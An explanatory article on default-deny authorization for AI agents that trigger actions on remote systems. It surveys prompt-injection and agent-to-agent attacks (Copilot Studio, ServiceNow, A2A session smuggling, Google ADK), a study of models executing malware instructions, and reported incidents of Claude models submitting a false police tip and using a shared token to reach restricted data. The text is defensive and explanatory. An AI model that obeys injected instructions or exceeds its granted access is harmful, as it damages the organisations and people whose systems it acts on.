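# Default-deny authorization for AI agents that trigger actions on remote systems

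## Who may trigger an action on another system

Default-deny authorization is a method of access control that refuses every request unless a policy explicitly permits it. For AI agents, it governs a fairly new kind of request, which a language model composes on one organization's computers to trigger an action on another's, such as restarting a failed service or rolling back a release. The action affects the receiving organization's machines, even though that organization did not build the agent and cannot see what text went into the model.

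An *agent* here is software in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out through tools, which are functions that the surrounding program gives the model. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act on decisions the model makes while it runs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes them more broadly as systems that decide and act with limited human supervision. Under either definition, a program in which a model decides whether a server needs restarting is an agent, but a job that restarts the server every night at 03:00 is not. A *runbook* is a stored, reviewed procedure with named inputs that a person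 or program can start.

In an invented example used throughout, a retailer runs an incident agent that watches the shop's checkout and tries to repair faults. Checkout depends on a separate company, a payments provider. When card payments begin to time out, the agent asks the provider's system to run the runbook "restart-service" on "payments-api". The retailer's system is the *sender* and the provider's system is the *receiver*. Each company is its own *trust domain*, a set of systems under one authority that issues identities and sets policy. The two companies are *peers*. An agreement between them to accept some of each other's identities or requests is a *federation*.

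The request passes through five places, and somebody could say no at each of them.

1. **Model output.** The model produces text that names a tool and its inputs. Nothing has happened yet. The program around the model can throw the text away, and the retailer need not have offered the model such a tool in the first place.
2. **Sender.** The retailer's ordinary code turns the text into a request and attaches a credential. The retailer's policy can refuse here. Once the request leaves, the retailer has lost control of it.
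3. **Network.** A gateway or firewall can drop the traffic. It usually knows where the traffic came from, and has no idea whether tonight is a bad night to restart "payments-api".
4. **Receiver.** The provider's system checks who is asking, looks for a *grant* (a recorded permission that lets a named peer request named actions on named resources) and decides. It may also wait for an engineer to agree.
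5. **Runbook.** The procedure starts. Its first step can still halt it, for instance if a settlement batch is running. After the restart command goes out, a refusal comes too late.

*Default deny* means that the receiver refuses a request unless there is an explicit grant for that action. The opposite is *implicit trust*, where the receiver accepts a request without such a grant because of where it came from or who relayed it. This rarely looks reckless to the people who set it up, because the traffic came over a private link or the partner had already approved it.

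*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the NIST publication that many later guidelines build on, rejects trust based solely on network location or device ownership. It compares the problem to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and everyone near the gates then counts as trusted. The checkpoint cannot apply any policy past the spot where it stands, so the trusted area behind it should be as small as possible. If the gateway in step 3 makes the only check, the trusted area includes the provider's runbook system, "payments-api" and anyone else who got through. Moving the check to step 4, right in front of the runbook, reduces that area to almost nothing.

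### A genuine identity and a wrong request

*Authentication* establishes who is making a request, while *authorization* determines whether the requested action may run. Rose and colleagues treat them as discrete functions, and South describes authorization as the central question for any service: may this agent perform this action, on behalf of this entity, at this time? Authentication establishes only the "who" in that question.

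Suppose the retailer's agent presents a certificate, and the provider verifies that its signature is valid, that it belongs to the retailer and that it has not expired. The provider's records hold only one grant for the retailer, which lets it run "check-status" on "payments-api". The agent has asked for "restart-service", and "payments-api" serves every merchant the provider has. The provider should refuse, and a better identity check would not change that. Even if the retailer had a grant for the restart, the provider could still refuse for an hour while its engineers move a database. The phrase "at this time" in South's question covers such temporary refusals.

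In practice, callers often identify themselves with something weaker than a certificate. Fisher and Galluzzo, in NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, point out that a static API key does not prove identity, since anyone who has the key can make the call. They describe people giving agents such keys, and their own passwords, because it is the quickest way to get a workflow running. A receiver that accepts such a key has skipped authorization, and its authentication is weak too.

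Booth and colleagues ask for public comment on the open question of how an agent should prove its authority for one specific action. Their first project focuses on agents inside an enterprise, where control and visibility are greater, and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The retailer and the payments provider fall somewhere between those two cases, because the provider knows the company but does not manage the agent.

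The retailer's approval is not enough, because it shows only that the retailer wants the restart and gives the provider no information about the other merchants. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that an agent's workflow needs a separate authorization decision at each trust boundary, because a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. Here, *re-acceptance* means the receiver's own new decision to run a request that the sender has already authorized. The term is not standard, but the idea is fairly common under other names, such as checking each request at a policy decision point.

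### The confused deputy

A request can pass both checks and still be wrong, because the program that sent it was serving somebody else's purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the standard account of this problem, tells what it calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on the use of language features to a file, (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. The billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. A user learned that name and supplied it as the debugging file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because of the license, and the billing information was lost.

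Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot reject every output file in another directory, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot reject every file in SYSX, because a user with proper access might want to write a file there. It could reject (SYSX)BILL by name, but other files were also sensitive, and someone would have to edit the compiler whenever another appeared. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the license. When Hardy last counted, the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen ANDs and ORs.

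Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources, the user and the license, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to write there. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to give. Hardy worked for a company that built an operating system on this principle, so the paper is partly advocacy, but its diagnosis holds whether or not one accepts his solution.

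The incident agent can end up in the same position as the compiler. Suppose the provider has since granted the retailer the restart action, and the agent reads customer complaints as part of its diagnosis. Someone with no rights at either company writes a complaint that reads like a support note, saying that checkout is frozen and the known fix is to restart "payments-api". The model accepts this, and the agent sends the request. The certificate and the grant are genuine, and the provider agreed to this very action, but a stranger chose the target of a request made with the retailer's authority.

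The provider's program for executing runbooks is a less visible deputy, in nearly the same position as Hardy's compiler. It probably runs under an account that can restart any service in the company, since that is its job, and it takes the service's name from outside. If it restarts any service named in a request, a peer with permission to restart one minor service can name "payments-api" instead, and the program will use its own authority to restart it.

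Security agencies have begun to describe the same pattern. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organization evaluates the agent's permissions once, at deployment, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted identity carried out every step. The scenario is invented, as are the details of Hardy's story, and neither shows how often this happens.

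The old cures work less well when the deputy is a language model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A database can keep instructions and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text, so a sentence in a customer complaint reaches it in the same form as a sentence from the retailer's engineers. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone exploits this by planting instructions in material that the model will read. David C argues that designers can reduce the risk but may never remove it, and passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges.

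An incident agent is of little use if it cannot read error reports, but under the rule, an agent that reads complaints from the public should not be able to restart anything. One solution is to let the agent read reports and propose actions, and have ordinary code or a person decide whether to carry them out. David C's advice is consistent with this approach, since it emphasizes deterministic safeguards outside the model more than filters that try to keep bad text away from it.

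### Ambient authority and named authority

The compiler's mistake was so easy to make because of what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls *ambient authority*, which is authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by magic if it deems the person worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting any particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to what the program's account is allowed to do.

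In the ambient-authority version of the restart, the message contains two names, "restart-service" and "payments-api", and the outcome depends on what the provider's runbook account can reach. The request could instead also name its authority, by asking to run "restart-service" on "payments-api" under the grant that the provider recorded for this retailer. The runbook system then acts only within that grant. If the grant covers a different service, the request fails, even if the runbook account has access to "payments-api". This handles the confused-deputy problem on the provider's side quite well.

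Named authority does less to protect the deputy on the retailer's side. Miller and colleagues claim only that it makes confusion avoidable. A program must also keep each authority tied to its proper purpose, and one that tries every credential it holds until one works can still be confused. Agents are prone to this. NIST's bloggers warn that agents try several paths to a goal and may pick up orphaned credentials along the way. The incident agent that read the planted complaint did choose the correct credential for its action, but it did so for a bad reason, and no credential format records whether the reason for using a credential was good.

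### What agents change

Sceptics see little new in this. South treats an agent that calls an outside service as an ordinary client application, to which decades of practice with web and mobile software apply, and Fisher and Galluzzo regard agents' identity problems as the ones the field has always had. The receiver has good reason to accept this view, since a script and an agent can send requests that are identical byte for byte.

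An engineer at the provider could in principle read a scheduled script's code and list every request it will ever send, but no one can do this for an agent. Zhou and Zhang's main contrast is that programmers fix the pattern of calls in code in conventional distributed systems, while an agent assembles its pattern at run time from natural language. A reviewer can list an agent's tools but cannot list when the agent will use them, in what order or with what inputs. An agent can also pursue a goal such as keeping a server up in many ways. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent that switches off security updates because they cause reboots.

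Some of the text that shapes those choices comes from outsiders, as the complaint did. A script reads untrusted input too, but its programmer decided what that input could influence. For agents, Zhou and Zhang propose separating what informs a decision from what authorizes it. A complaint can be evidence that checkout is frozen, but it should not authorize a restart.

Agents also pass work to other agents. The incident agent might start a sub-agent to handle payments, and that sub-agent might call a tool from a third company. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that operators cannot always see these chains. A sub-agent can also carry on after its parent has changed the plan, so the restart request may reach the provider after checkout has recovered and nobody at the retailer wants it any more.

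The restart is legitimate only if the retailer's policy allows the request to be sent and the provider has explicitly enabled trust for that retailer by name. The request needs a credential that shows who is making it and what they may ask for. The provider makes its own decision when the request arrives, and a person may have to approve an action this disruptive. Either company must be able to withdraw trust, even while a request is waiting, and both need an audit record of who allowed what.

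## Cases where implicit trust failed

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found several products in which a person with few rights, or none, could make someone else's agent act. In each product the receiving system relied on implicit trust, because something about the request made it look safe. Most of these cases arose on one vendor's platform, inside one customer's systems. The payments provider could draw the same mistaken conclusions about the retailer, and it would know even less about the agent on the other end. The conclusions fall into five kinds:

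- *Trust by co-location*: the request comes from an agent in the same environment, so the receiver accepts it.
- *Trust by discovery*: one agent can find another in a directory, so it may use it.
- *Trust by asserted identity*: the request names a user, so the receiver treats it as that user's request.
- *Trust by earlier conversation*: the session began with a legitimate request, so whatever follows in the session counts as legitimate too.
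- *Trust by relay through a stronger agent*: the request arrives from an agent with high privileges, so the receiver ignores who influenced that agent.

### Agents in the same environment

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents with little programming. In 2025 Microsoft added Connected Agents, a feature that lets one agent call another. For example, a developer who has set up an agent to send official email can reuse it from a second agent. Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents*, a post from the research arm of a company that sells security software for agents, reports that Copilot Studio turns the feature on by default for every new agent. This opens parts of the agent's knowledge, tools and topics to all other agents in the same environment, the space in which an organization keeps a group of agents and their data.

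By default, anyone who can build agents in an environment can use everyone else's. This is probably fine for a team of three people, but it is a poor default where the environment also includes guests, contractors and departing employees. In the demonstration, a customer support agent can send email from the company's support address. It has to use the company's mailbox because customers expect to hear from support, not from an individual's account. The researchers connected a second agent to the first and sent emails that appeared to come from the company. An attacker could also open the second agent to the public, which would let any anonymous visitor send mail in the company's name.

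A second default makes this worse. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, explains in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that Copilot Studio's tools use their creator's credentials unless someone changes the setting. An agent that calls a tool therefore also gets the authority of the tool's creator, much as Tymshare's users got the compiler's license along with the compiler. Zenity Labs found no trace of such calls in the called agent's activity log, so the creator is unlikely to notice them.

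Zenity Labs records no response from Microsoft. It advises customers to turn off the Connected Agents feature before publishing an agent, to make sensitive tools authenticate their callers, and to assume that anyone on the internet can reach an agent that has the feature on. That last assumption is stricter than the facts require, but it is easy to remember. Microsoft's guide to Copilot Studio's risks (2026) covers related mistakes, such as agents that a whole organization can use or that require no authentication, and recommends limits on sharing. Those limits control which people may use an agent, whereas the Connected Agents switch controls access by other agents. As Zenity Labs describes it, the switch admits either every other agent in the environment or none, so an owner who wants to let in one colleague's agent has to let in all of them. A default-deny version would be off by default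 and ask the owner to name each agent that may call.

In the invented example, the payments provider would repeat the error if it gave all its merchants a shared workspace and let any agent there start any runbook. A florist's agent could then restart "payments-api" for every merchant.

### Agents that recruit one another

Large organizations use ServiceNow's software to handle IT tickets and similar internal requests, and Now Assist is its set of AI features. Now Assist agents can find and call one another even when nobody has placed them in a common workflow. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, found that this depends on three settings, all on by default. The language model must support discovery, and both models available to customers did. The agents must belong to the same team, and the software puts all agents on the same chat channel into one team, often without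 the customer realizing it. Each agent must also be "discoverable", and publishing an agent makes it so. When one agent cannot finish a task, a component called the orchestrator searches the team for another that can.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorizes incident tickets, and the other reads, creates and updates records. Using an account that could write tickets but not read other users' tickets, he put instructions in a ticket's description. When the administrator asked the first agent to categorize that ticket, it invoked the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into one belonging to the low-privileged user. In other tests, the agents gave a user the administrator role or emailed records outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout.

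The ordinary access rules also worked as configured. By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who started the conversation. Security advice often recommends this because it stops users from gaining the greater rights of an agent's owner. Here, an administrator started the conversation, but someone else wrote the instructions. The attack would have failed under a rule that David C passes on, that a model should drop to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. After reading the ticket, the agent would have had only the ticket writer's rights, which did not include opening the confidential record.

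ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behavior was intended, and updated the documentation to make this clearer. He agrees that it is not a bug, and The Hacker News (November 2025) quotes him calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". The fix is therefore to change the configuration. Costello advises customers to divide agents into small teams, each with one job, and to require a person's approval before any tool changes records or sends email. He concedes that separate teams only limit the damage to what the agents in one team can do.

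The payments provider might well publish a catalogue of its runbooks so that the retailer's engineers know "restart-service" exists and can telephone to ask for it. Publishing the catalogue does no harm by itself, but it becomes harmful when the runbook system treats a listing as permission to run the runbook.

### An email address as proof of identity

Costello's next finding at AppOmni, which he named BodySnatcher, was a more conventional security flaw that led to an agent. ServiceNow has an interface through which outside chat programs, such as Slack, pass messages to its chatbot. ServiceNow makes two checks. It first requires a secret that serves as the chat program's password. It then links the outside person to a ServiceNow account and runs all of that person's requests under that account.

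When ServiceNow extended the interface to outside AI agents, it shipped the same fixed secret to every customer, so the secret could not identify any particular caller. The second check required only an email address. The design relied on whoever held the secret being an honest program that had already established who its user was. Someone without an account who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could act as that administrator without going through the company's multi-factor authentication or single sign-on.

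Costello considers the risk from these two errors alone to be fairly small. Replies went to an address that the attacker did not control, so at worst the attacker could send support staff a convincing message while posing as a colleague. AI agents made it possible to take full control. Through the same interface, a caller could start any active agent that the impersonated user had permission to run, even if no administrator had deployed it to a channel. One of the example agents that ServiceNow shipped to customers could create records in any table. In Costello's demonstration, this agent created a new account and gave that account administrator rights.

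The agent asked for confirmation before each of these steps, but it asked within the same conversation, so the impersonator could answer for the administrator. This weakens Costello's earlier advice on Now Assist, because an approval protects the receiver only if it comes from someone other than the requester, or at least through a channel the requester does not control.

AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on October 30 by replacing the secret and removing the powerful example agent. NIST's public record, *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, followed in January 2026 with ServiceNow's own severity score of 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the agent better than the identity check. Costello thinks ServiceNow's changes fix only one instance of the problem, since customers can build the same weakness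 into their own integrations. He recommends requiring a second authentication factor whenever the software links an outside person to an account, reviewing each agent before deployment, and removing unused agents.

A payments provider could easily build something similar by giving all its merchants one partner key and having each request state the merchant's name in a field. Any merchant, or anyone who stole the key from one, could then enter the retailer's name and use the retailer's grant.

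### Trust that builds up during a conversation

In the cases so far, a receiver was too ready to act for a sender, but senders sometimes trust the answers they get too much. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called this problem *agent session smuggling* and described it in Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that agents from different vendors and organizations use to find each other and exchange tasks. A2A sessions are stateful, so the agents remember earlier messages and can exchange several before a task is complete.

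Unit 42 built two demonstrations, each with a financial assistant that belongs to the user and a research assistant run by someone else. The user asks for news about the AI market, and the financial assistant passes the request to the research assistant, which asks questions of its own before answering. In the first demonstration, these look like harmless requests for clarification, but over several exchanges the financial assistant reveals its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. Its log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer. In the second, the research assistant gets the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user never asked for. The user of an ordinary chat window would probably see only the news summary.

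The failure came from how developers build agents, not from a default setting. Agents tend to treat a collaborator's later messages as part of the task they started themselves. Unit 42 states that it found no vulnerability in A2A itself. Any protocol with memory would have the same problem. Unit 42 chose A2A because it is meant to connect agents across organizations, and considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents.

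No product was faulty, so there was no owner to issue a patch. Unit 42's main recommendation is to have a person confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. It also suggests that the client agent record the purpose of the original request and end the session if the other agent strays from it. This would probably catch a share purchase in the middle of a news request, but it seems less likely to catch the clarifying questions, since a good research assistant would ask some too. Signed descriptions of each agent would prevent impersonation but, as Unit 42 acknowledges, they do not help when an attacker has taken control of a genuine partner's agent.

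Suppose the provider's system responds to the retailer's restart request by asking about recent error logs, then requests the checkout service's configuration, and then the credentials in that configuration. The retailer had good reasons to open the session, but those reasons do not justify disclosing the credentials. The retailer needs a policy for what its agent may disclose or do in reply, just as the provider needs one for what its system will run.

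### A public agent with a trusted account

The most complicated case comes from Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents. Google keeps the Python version in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can report an issue or propose a code change. Google used agents to help run it. Some read whatever the public submitted and added labels and comments. Others reviewed or wrote code, and only people with a recognized role in the project could start them, by posting a comment containing a certain command.

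*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for the security company Pillar Security, describes a flaw in how Google restricted who could start some of its AI agents. These agents accepted a command only if the account that posted it had collaborator status, on the assumption that a collaborator's comment expressed a collaborator's decision. But Google had also given that status to the agent that sorted proposals from the public, which posted from an ordinary user account rather than a bot account. An outsider could not start the restricted agents directly, but could write a proposal that led the public agent to post the command, and its comment would pass the check.

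Lisichkin tried this in his own test copy of the setup, and it worked. The restricted agent's access token allowed it to edit other people's comments and post reviews that approved a change. An attacker could therefore fake both a maintainer's request to review a harmful change and an automated review that found nothing wrong with it. Within days, Google added two more automated workflows with the same weakness. One analyzed issues filed by the public, and the other wrote code to fix them when a collaborator gave the command. The workflow that wrote code held a long-lived access token and a key to a Google Cloud project. Google had tried to restrict its agent to a short list of programs, but one of them could launch others, so an outsider who opened an issue might have been able to run any command on the machine.

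Google accepted the first report on June 3, 2026, and the second on June 5. By July 2 it had removed the newer workflows, and on July 21 it confirmed the second fix. It also hardened the repository against the first attack but declined to pay a reward, because a maintainer would still have had to merge the harmful change. In response to the second report, it said that code goes through a further internal review before reaching Google's own codebase. Lisichkin largely accepts that these human checks would have prevented a compromise. But the first attack was aimed at the maintainer, and a maintainer who sees a false record of reviews is less likely to catch a harmful change, which weakens Google's argument. The second attack might not have needed a maintainer, depending on what the stolen token could do, which Lisichkin could not determine from outside.

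His main recommendations are to give each agent its own narrow identity, separate from any human account, and to put a control that injected text cannot forge between public and privileged agents. Two weeks after his report, Saboo and Dong (2026) warned on Google's developer blog, in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, that perimeter security cannot monitor how an agent behaves internally, because the model chooses its own path.

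The payments provider could have the same gap if its helpdesk agent read messages from merchants and posted through an account belonging to the on-call engineers. The runbook system accepts restart requests from that account, so the retailer might be able to trigger a restart by sending the helpdesk a persuasive message, even though it has no grant for "restart-service".

### Whether models obey other agents more readily than users

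Language models are less cautious about requests from other models than about requests from strangers. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 language models that were current in July 2025. They built three small applications and tried to get each model to install malware on the computer it was running on.

In the first application, the attacker was the user and typed a prompt that mixed a harmless request with a harmful one. In the second, an honest user asked an ordinary question, and the agent looked up a document that the attacker had altered. In the third, one agent read the altered document and passed its instructions to a second agent, which could run commands and never dealt with the user directly. The team used the same malware each time and tried several wordings of the instructions around it.

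| Source of the harmful instruction | Models that ran it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 | 94.4% |
| An altered document | 15 of 18 | 83.3% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | 100% |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and skip the safeguards they apply to people. Their results support this only weakly. Of the 18 models, one more failed when the source was another agent than when it was a user, and three more than when it was a document. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The percentages also show only how many models failed, not how often each one did.

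The second agent may have obeyed because it lacked context rather than because it was especially deferential to its peers. It saw only what the first agent passed on, so it had less to be suspicious about than a model that could see the document itself. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it is decent evidence for the weaker claim that a model which refuses a harmful instruction from one source may carry out the same instruction from another.

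These rates come from models that are well over a year old, and developers have since released several generations of new ones. Lisichkin's tests in mid-2026 are more recent, but they cover only one setup and give no failure rate. The model ignored his first attempts, then complied after he reworded them. The exact rate makes little difference to a receiver. The payments provider does not know which model the retailer uses or when the retailer might replace it, so it cannot count on the model to refuse.

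### Receivers that are open to everyone

An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker if a receiver accepts requests from anyone. On October 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on what its Claude models had done on real websites during tests and internal work. The report sorts the cases into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction to reach data, and using link-shortening services to escape a tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal.

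In the best-known case, on July 18, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a page from a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched "the description". According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page described no suspect, and Anthropic believes that the model was writing sample content and did not intend to deceive anyone. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or send anything destructive, but as The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports, it had not prohibited filling in forms.

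The police site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators. Officials have not explained why the filter caught it, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a sound safeguard or luck. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Unlike the other receivers here, a tip line has to accept messages from strangers. If it required a grant from every sender, it would lose the anonymous witnesses it exists for. It can still apply default deny by taking no action on a tip until someone has looked at it, which is roughly how the Philadelphia site worked. This fits well with Zhou and Zhang's distinction between what informs a decision and what authorizes it. The provider could likewise let anybody report that checkout is down but allow very few senders to restart anything.

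Other cases in the report involve receivers that had less reason to be open. Search Engine Journal describes a local government's property map that sends an access token to every visitor's browser. Claude Mythos 5 used the token to query the map's server directly and reached data that the public normally pays for. The site's designers presumably expected requests with that token to come from the map. Like the secret in BodySnatcher, though, the token could not identify the sender, because every visitor received it.

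In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A person could make this mistake too. A receiver can guard against it by requiring a separate confirmation for actions that are hard to undo, so that one mistaken click does not commit the sender.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), it is changing its training to make such behavior less likely. These changes apply only to Anthropic's own agents, so they do not protect websites from agents built by other companies. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent reportedly entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without authorization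 during a security test.

### Demonstrations and attacks

Apart from the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, the cases above are demonstrations. The researchers attacked agents they had set up themselves and named no victims. Unit 42 says it has not observed session smuggling in the wild. Red Hot Cyber quotes ServiceNow as unaware of any exploitation of BodySnatcher against its customers, and the severity score in NIST's record of the flaw includes a code for flaws with a published proof of concept and no reported attacks.

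Press reports sometimes blur the difference between a demonstration and a real attack. Cyber Security News wrote that attackers were already exploiting Connected Agents and cited Zenity Labs for the method, but Zenity Labs' post contains a scenario and a proof of concept and mentions no real attack. Lisichkin calls the ADK case the first practical example of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The flaw was in a production system, but he tested the crucial step, from the public agent to the restricted one, in his own copy. Someone else had already got the real public agent to repeat a planted phrase, and Lisichkin gave Google a log of further attempts by other people. Outsiders were therefore probing the live system, though there is no sign that any of them reached the restricted agents.

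For agents that trigger other agents, the public evidence so far consists mostly of flaws that researchers found before attackers did. Attackers have abused trust between companies by other means, as in the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, where they used stolen access tokens. The flaws in agent systems are not in much doubt, because ServiceNow confirmed that agents could recruit each other by design, and both ServiceNow and Google changed their systems after the reports. But Zenity, AppOmni, Palo Alto Networks and Pillar Security all sell protection against the problems they describe, so they have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

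It is harder to know how often anyone has used these attacks. A called agent may keep no record of the call, as Zenity Labs found in Copilot Studio, so its owner could be attacked this way and have nothing to report.

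## Denying remote actions at the sender

The retailer's own code can stop a bad restart request before it leaves the company. The argument for having that code deny requests by default is about fifty years old.

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information in computers. Under one of them, *fail-safe defaults*, a system should start with no access and then identify the conditions that permit it. They trace this principle to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Their main reason for it is that mistakes are easier to notice. If a permission is missing, someone who should have access is refused, complains, and gets it fixed, whereas a missing prohibition lets in someone who should not have access and can go unnoticed because everything still works. They add that in a large system some objects will get too little thought, so it is safer if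 those start out closed.

Suppose the retailer lists what its incident agent must not do, such as rolling back a release. The payments provider then publishes a new runbook that moves all traffic out of a data center. The agent can request that runbook immediately, although nobody at the retailer has considered whether it should. If the retailer instead lists what the agent may do, its code blocks the request until an engineer adds the runbook to the list.

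### Permit and forbid rules

Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon developed, turns this principle into a decision procedure. Each request names a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context, which is a record of other relevant facts. Each policy either permits or forbids, and comes out as true, false or an error. The engine then applies three rules in order:

1. If any forbid policy is true, deny.
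2. Otherwise, if any permit policy is true, allow.
3. Otherwise, deny.

A request passes only if at least one permit matches and no forbid does. A later permit cannot override a forbid.

Say the retailer has two policies. The permit lets the incident agent request "restart-service" on "payments-api" while an incident is open. The forbid blocks all remote restarts when a context field called "change_freeze" is true, as it is during big sales. An incident is open in all three of these requests:

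| Request | Permit | Forbid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "change_freeze" is false | true | false | Allow |
| "change_freeze" is missing | true | error | Allow |
| Policy service is down | no answer | no answer | Depends on the calling code |

The second result occurs because reading a missing attribute causes an error, and Cedar skips any policy that causes one. According to a comment in Cedar's source code, the decision will be "as if the erroring policy did not exist". Cedar therefore ignores the forbid and applies the permit, and the restart request goes out, possibly in the middle of a sale. If the permit had depended on the missing attribute instead, Cedar would have skipped the permit and denied the request.

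Cedar's designers considered denying a request whenever any policy had an error, but decided against it because an application with 100 working policies might refuse everything after someone added a faulty 101st. This worry is reasonable for a large application, but less so for a handful of rules about restarting another company's payment system. Cedar reports errors along with its decision, so the retailer's code can treat any error as a refusal. The retailer could also move the condition into the permit, which would then require "change_freeze" to be present and false.

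Under Cedar's rule, an attacker who can keep a field out of a request can disable a forbid policy that depends on it. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, an authorization check for agents' tool calls that refuses any request it cannot fully evaluate. In a public contest to break it, 173 of the 2,419 refusals were for malformed requests, and attackers probably sent many of these on purpose.

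When the policy service is down, the calling code gets no answer. A *fail-closed* design treats this as a refusal. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) tested such an authorization layer under timeouts and with its kill switch on, and the layer denied or deferred all 200 requests. The drawback of failing closed is that the outage that stops checkout may also stop the policy service, and then the agent cannot ask for the restart. This is probably acceptable to the retailer, because an engineer can still telephone the provider.

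### An allowlist for industrial controllers

truST is open-source software for programming and running industrial controllers, the computers that operate machinery. Its Runtime Cloud feature lets a controller's software at one site send actions to controllers at another. One person maintains the project, and truST's *About* page discloses no production users, so it is useful as an example of a design and not as evidence from the field.

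truST's *Runtime Cloud Profiles* describes three modes: "dev" for local development, "plant" for a secured site and "wan" for connections between sites. In "wan" mode, the software denies every write to another site unless an allowlist includes it. truST's *Runtime Cloud Federation* goes through the setup on the sending side:

1. The operator configures an access token and encryption, selects "wan" and leaves the allowlist empty: `allow_write = []`.
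2. The operator runs a *preflight*, a dry run that checks whether an action would be allowed. It returns `allowed: false` and the code `permission_denied`, with a reason that mentions the allowlist.
3. The operator adds one rule, which allows the action `cfg_apply` (apply a configuration change) on the target `site-b/*`.
4. A repeated preflight returns `allowed: true`.
5. The operator dispatches the action, and the result includes an audit ID for each target.

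Only the second step tests the default denial, because an operator who tries only permitted actions cannot tell a working allowlist from one that allows everything.

The asterisk in `site-b/*` is a wildcard that matches every controller at site B, including any installed later. Before adding the rule, the operator could guarantee that this sender would write only to remote controllers that someone had approved by name. That guarantee no longer covers site B. The sender's rules allow it to change the configuration of any new controller there, and no refusal will alert anyone that the controller exists. Site B's staff also name their own controllers, so they partly decide what the sender's rule covers. The guide advises against wildcards in production without formal approval, but its own sample rule has one, and people tend to copy sample rules. A similar rule for `payments-provider/*` would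 let the retailer's agent send requests to the provider's settlement system as soon as that system appeared.

The sample rule also doesn't limit the configuration values, so the same permission might cover both changing the logging level and stopping a machine. An allowlist of actions gives little protection if one allowed action can do almost anything.

### Runbooks and free text

hoop.dev's *Your agents got demoted. Runbooks promote them back*, a post from a company that makes an access gateway, compares two ways of giving an agent access to a database. An agent that may run any SQL query writes the query itself and can affect the whole database. An agent that may run one reviewed script, which refreshes a group of users, chooses only the group and the number of days to look back.

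A shell or a broad API key is like the first kind of access. With a shell on the provider's machines, the retailer's agent could restart "payments-api", but it could also read the service's configuration or delete its logs. With the runbook, it can only ask for the restart.

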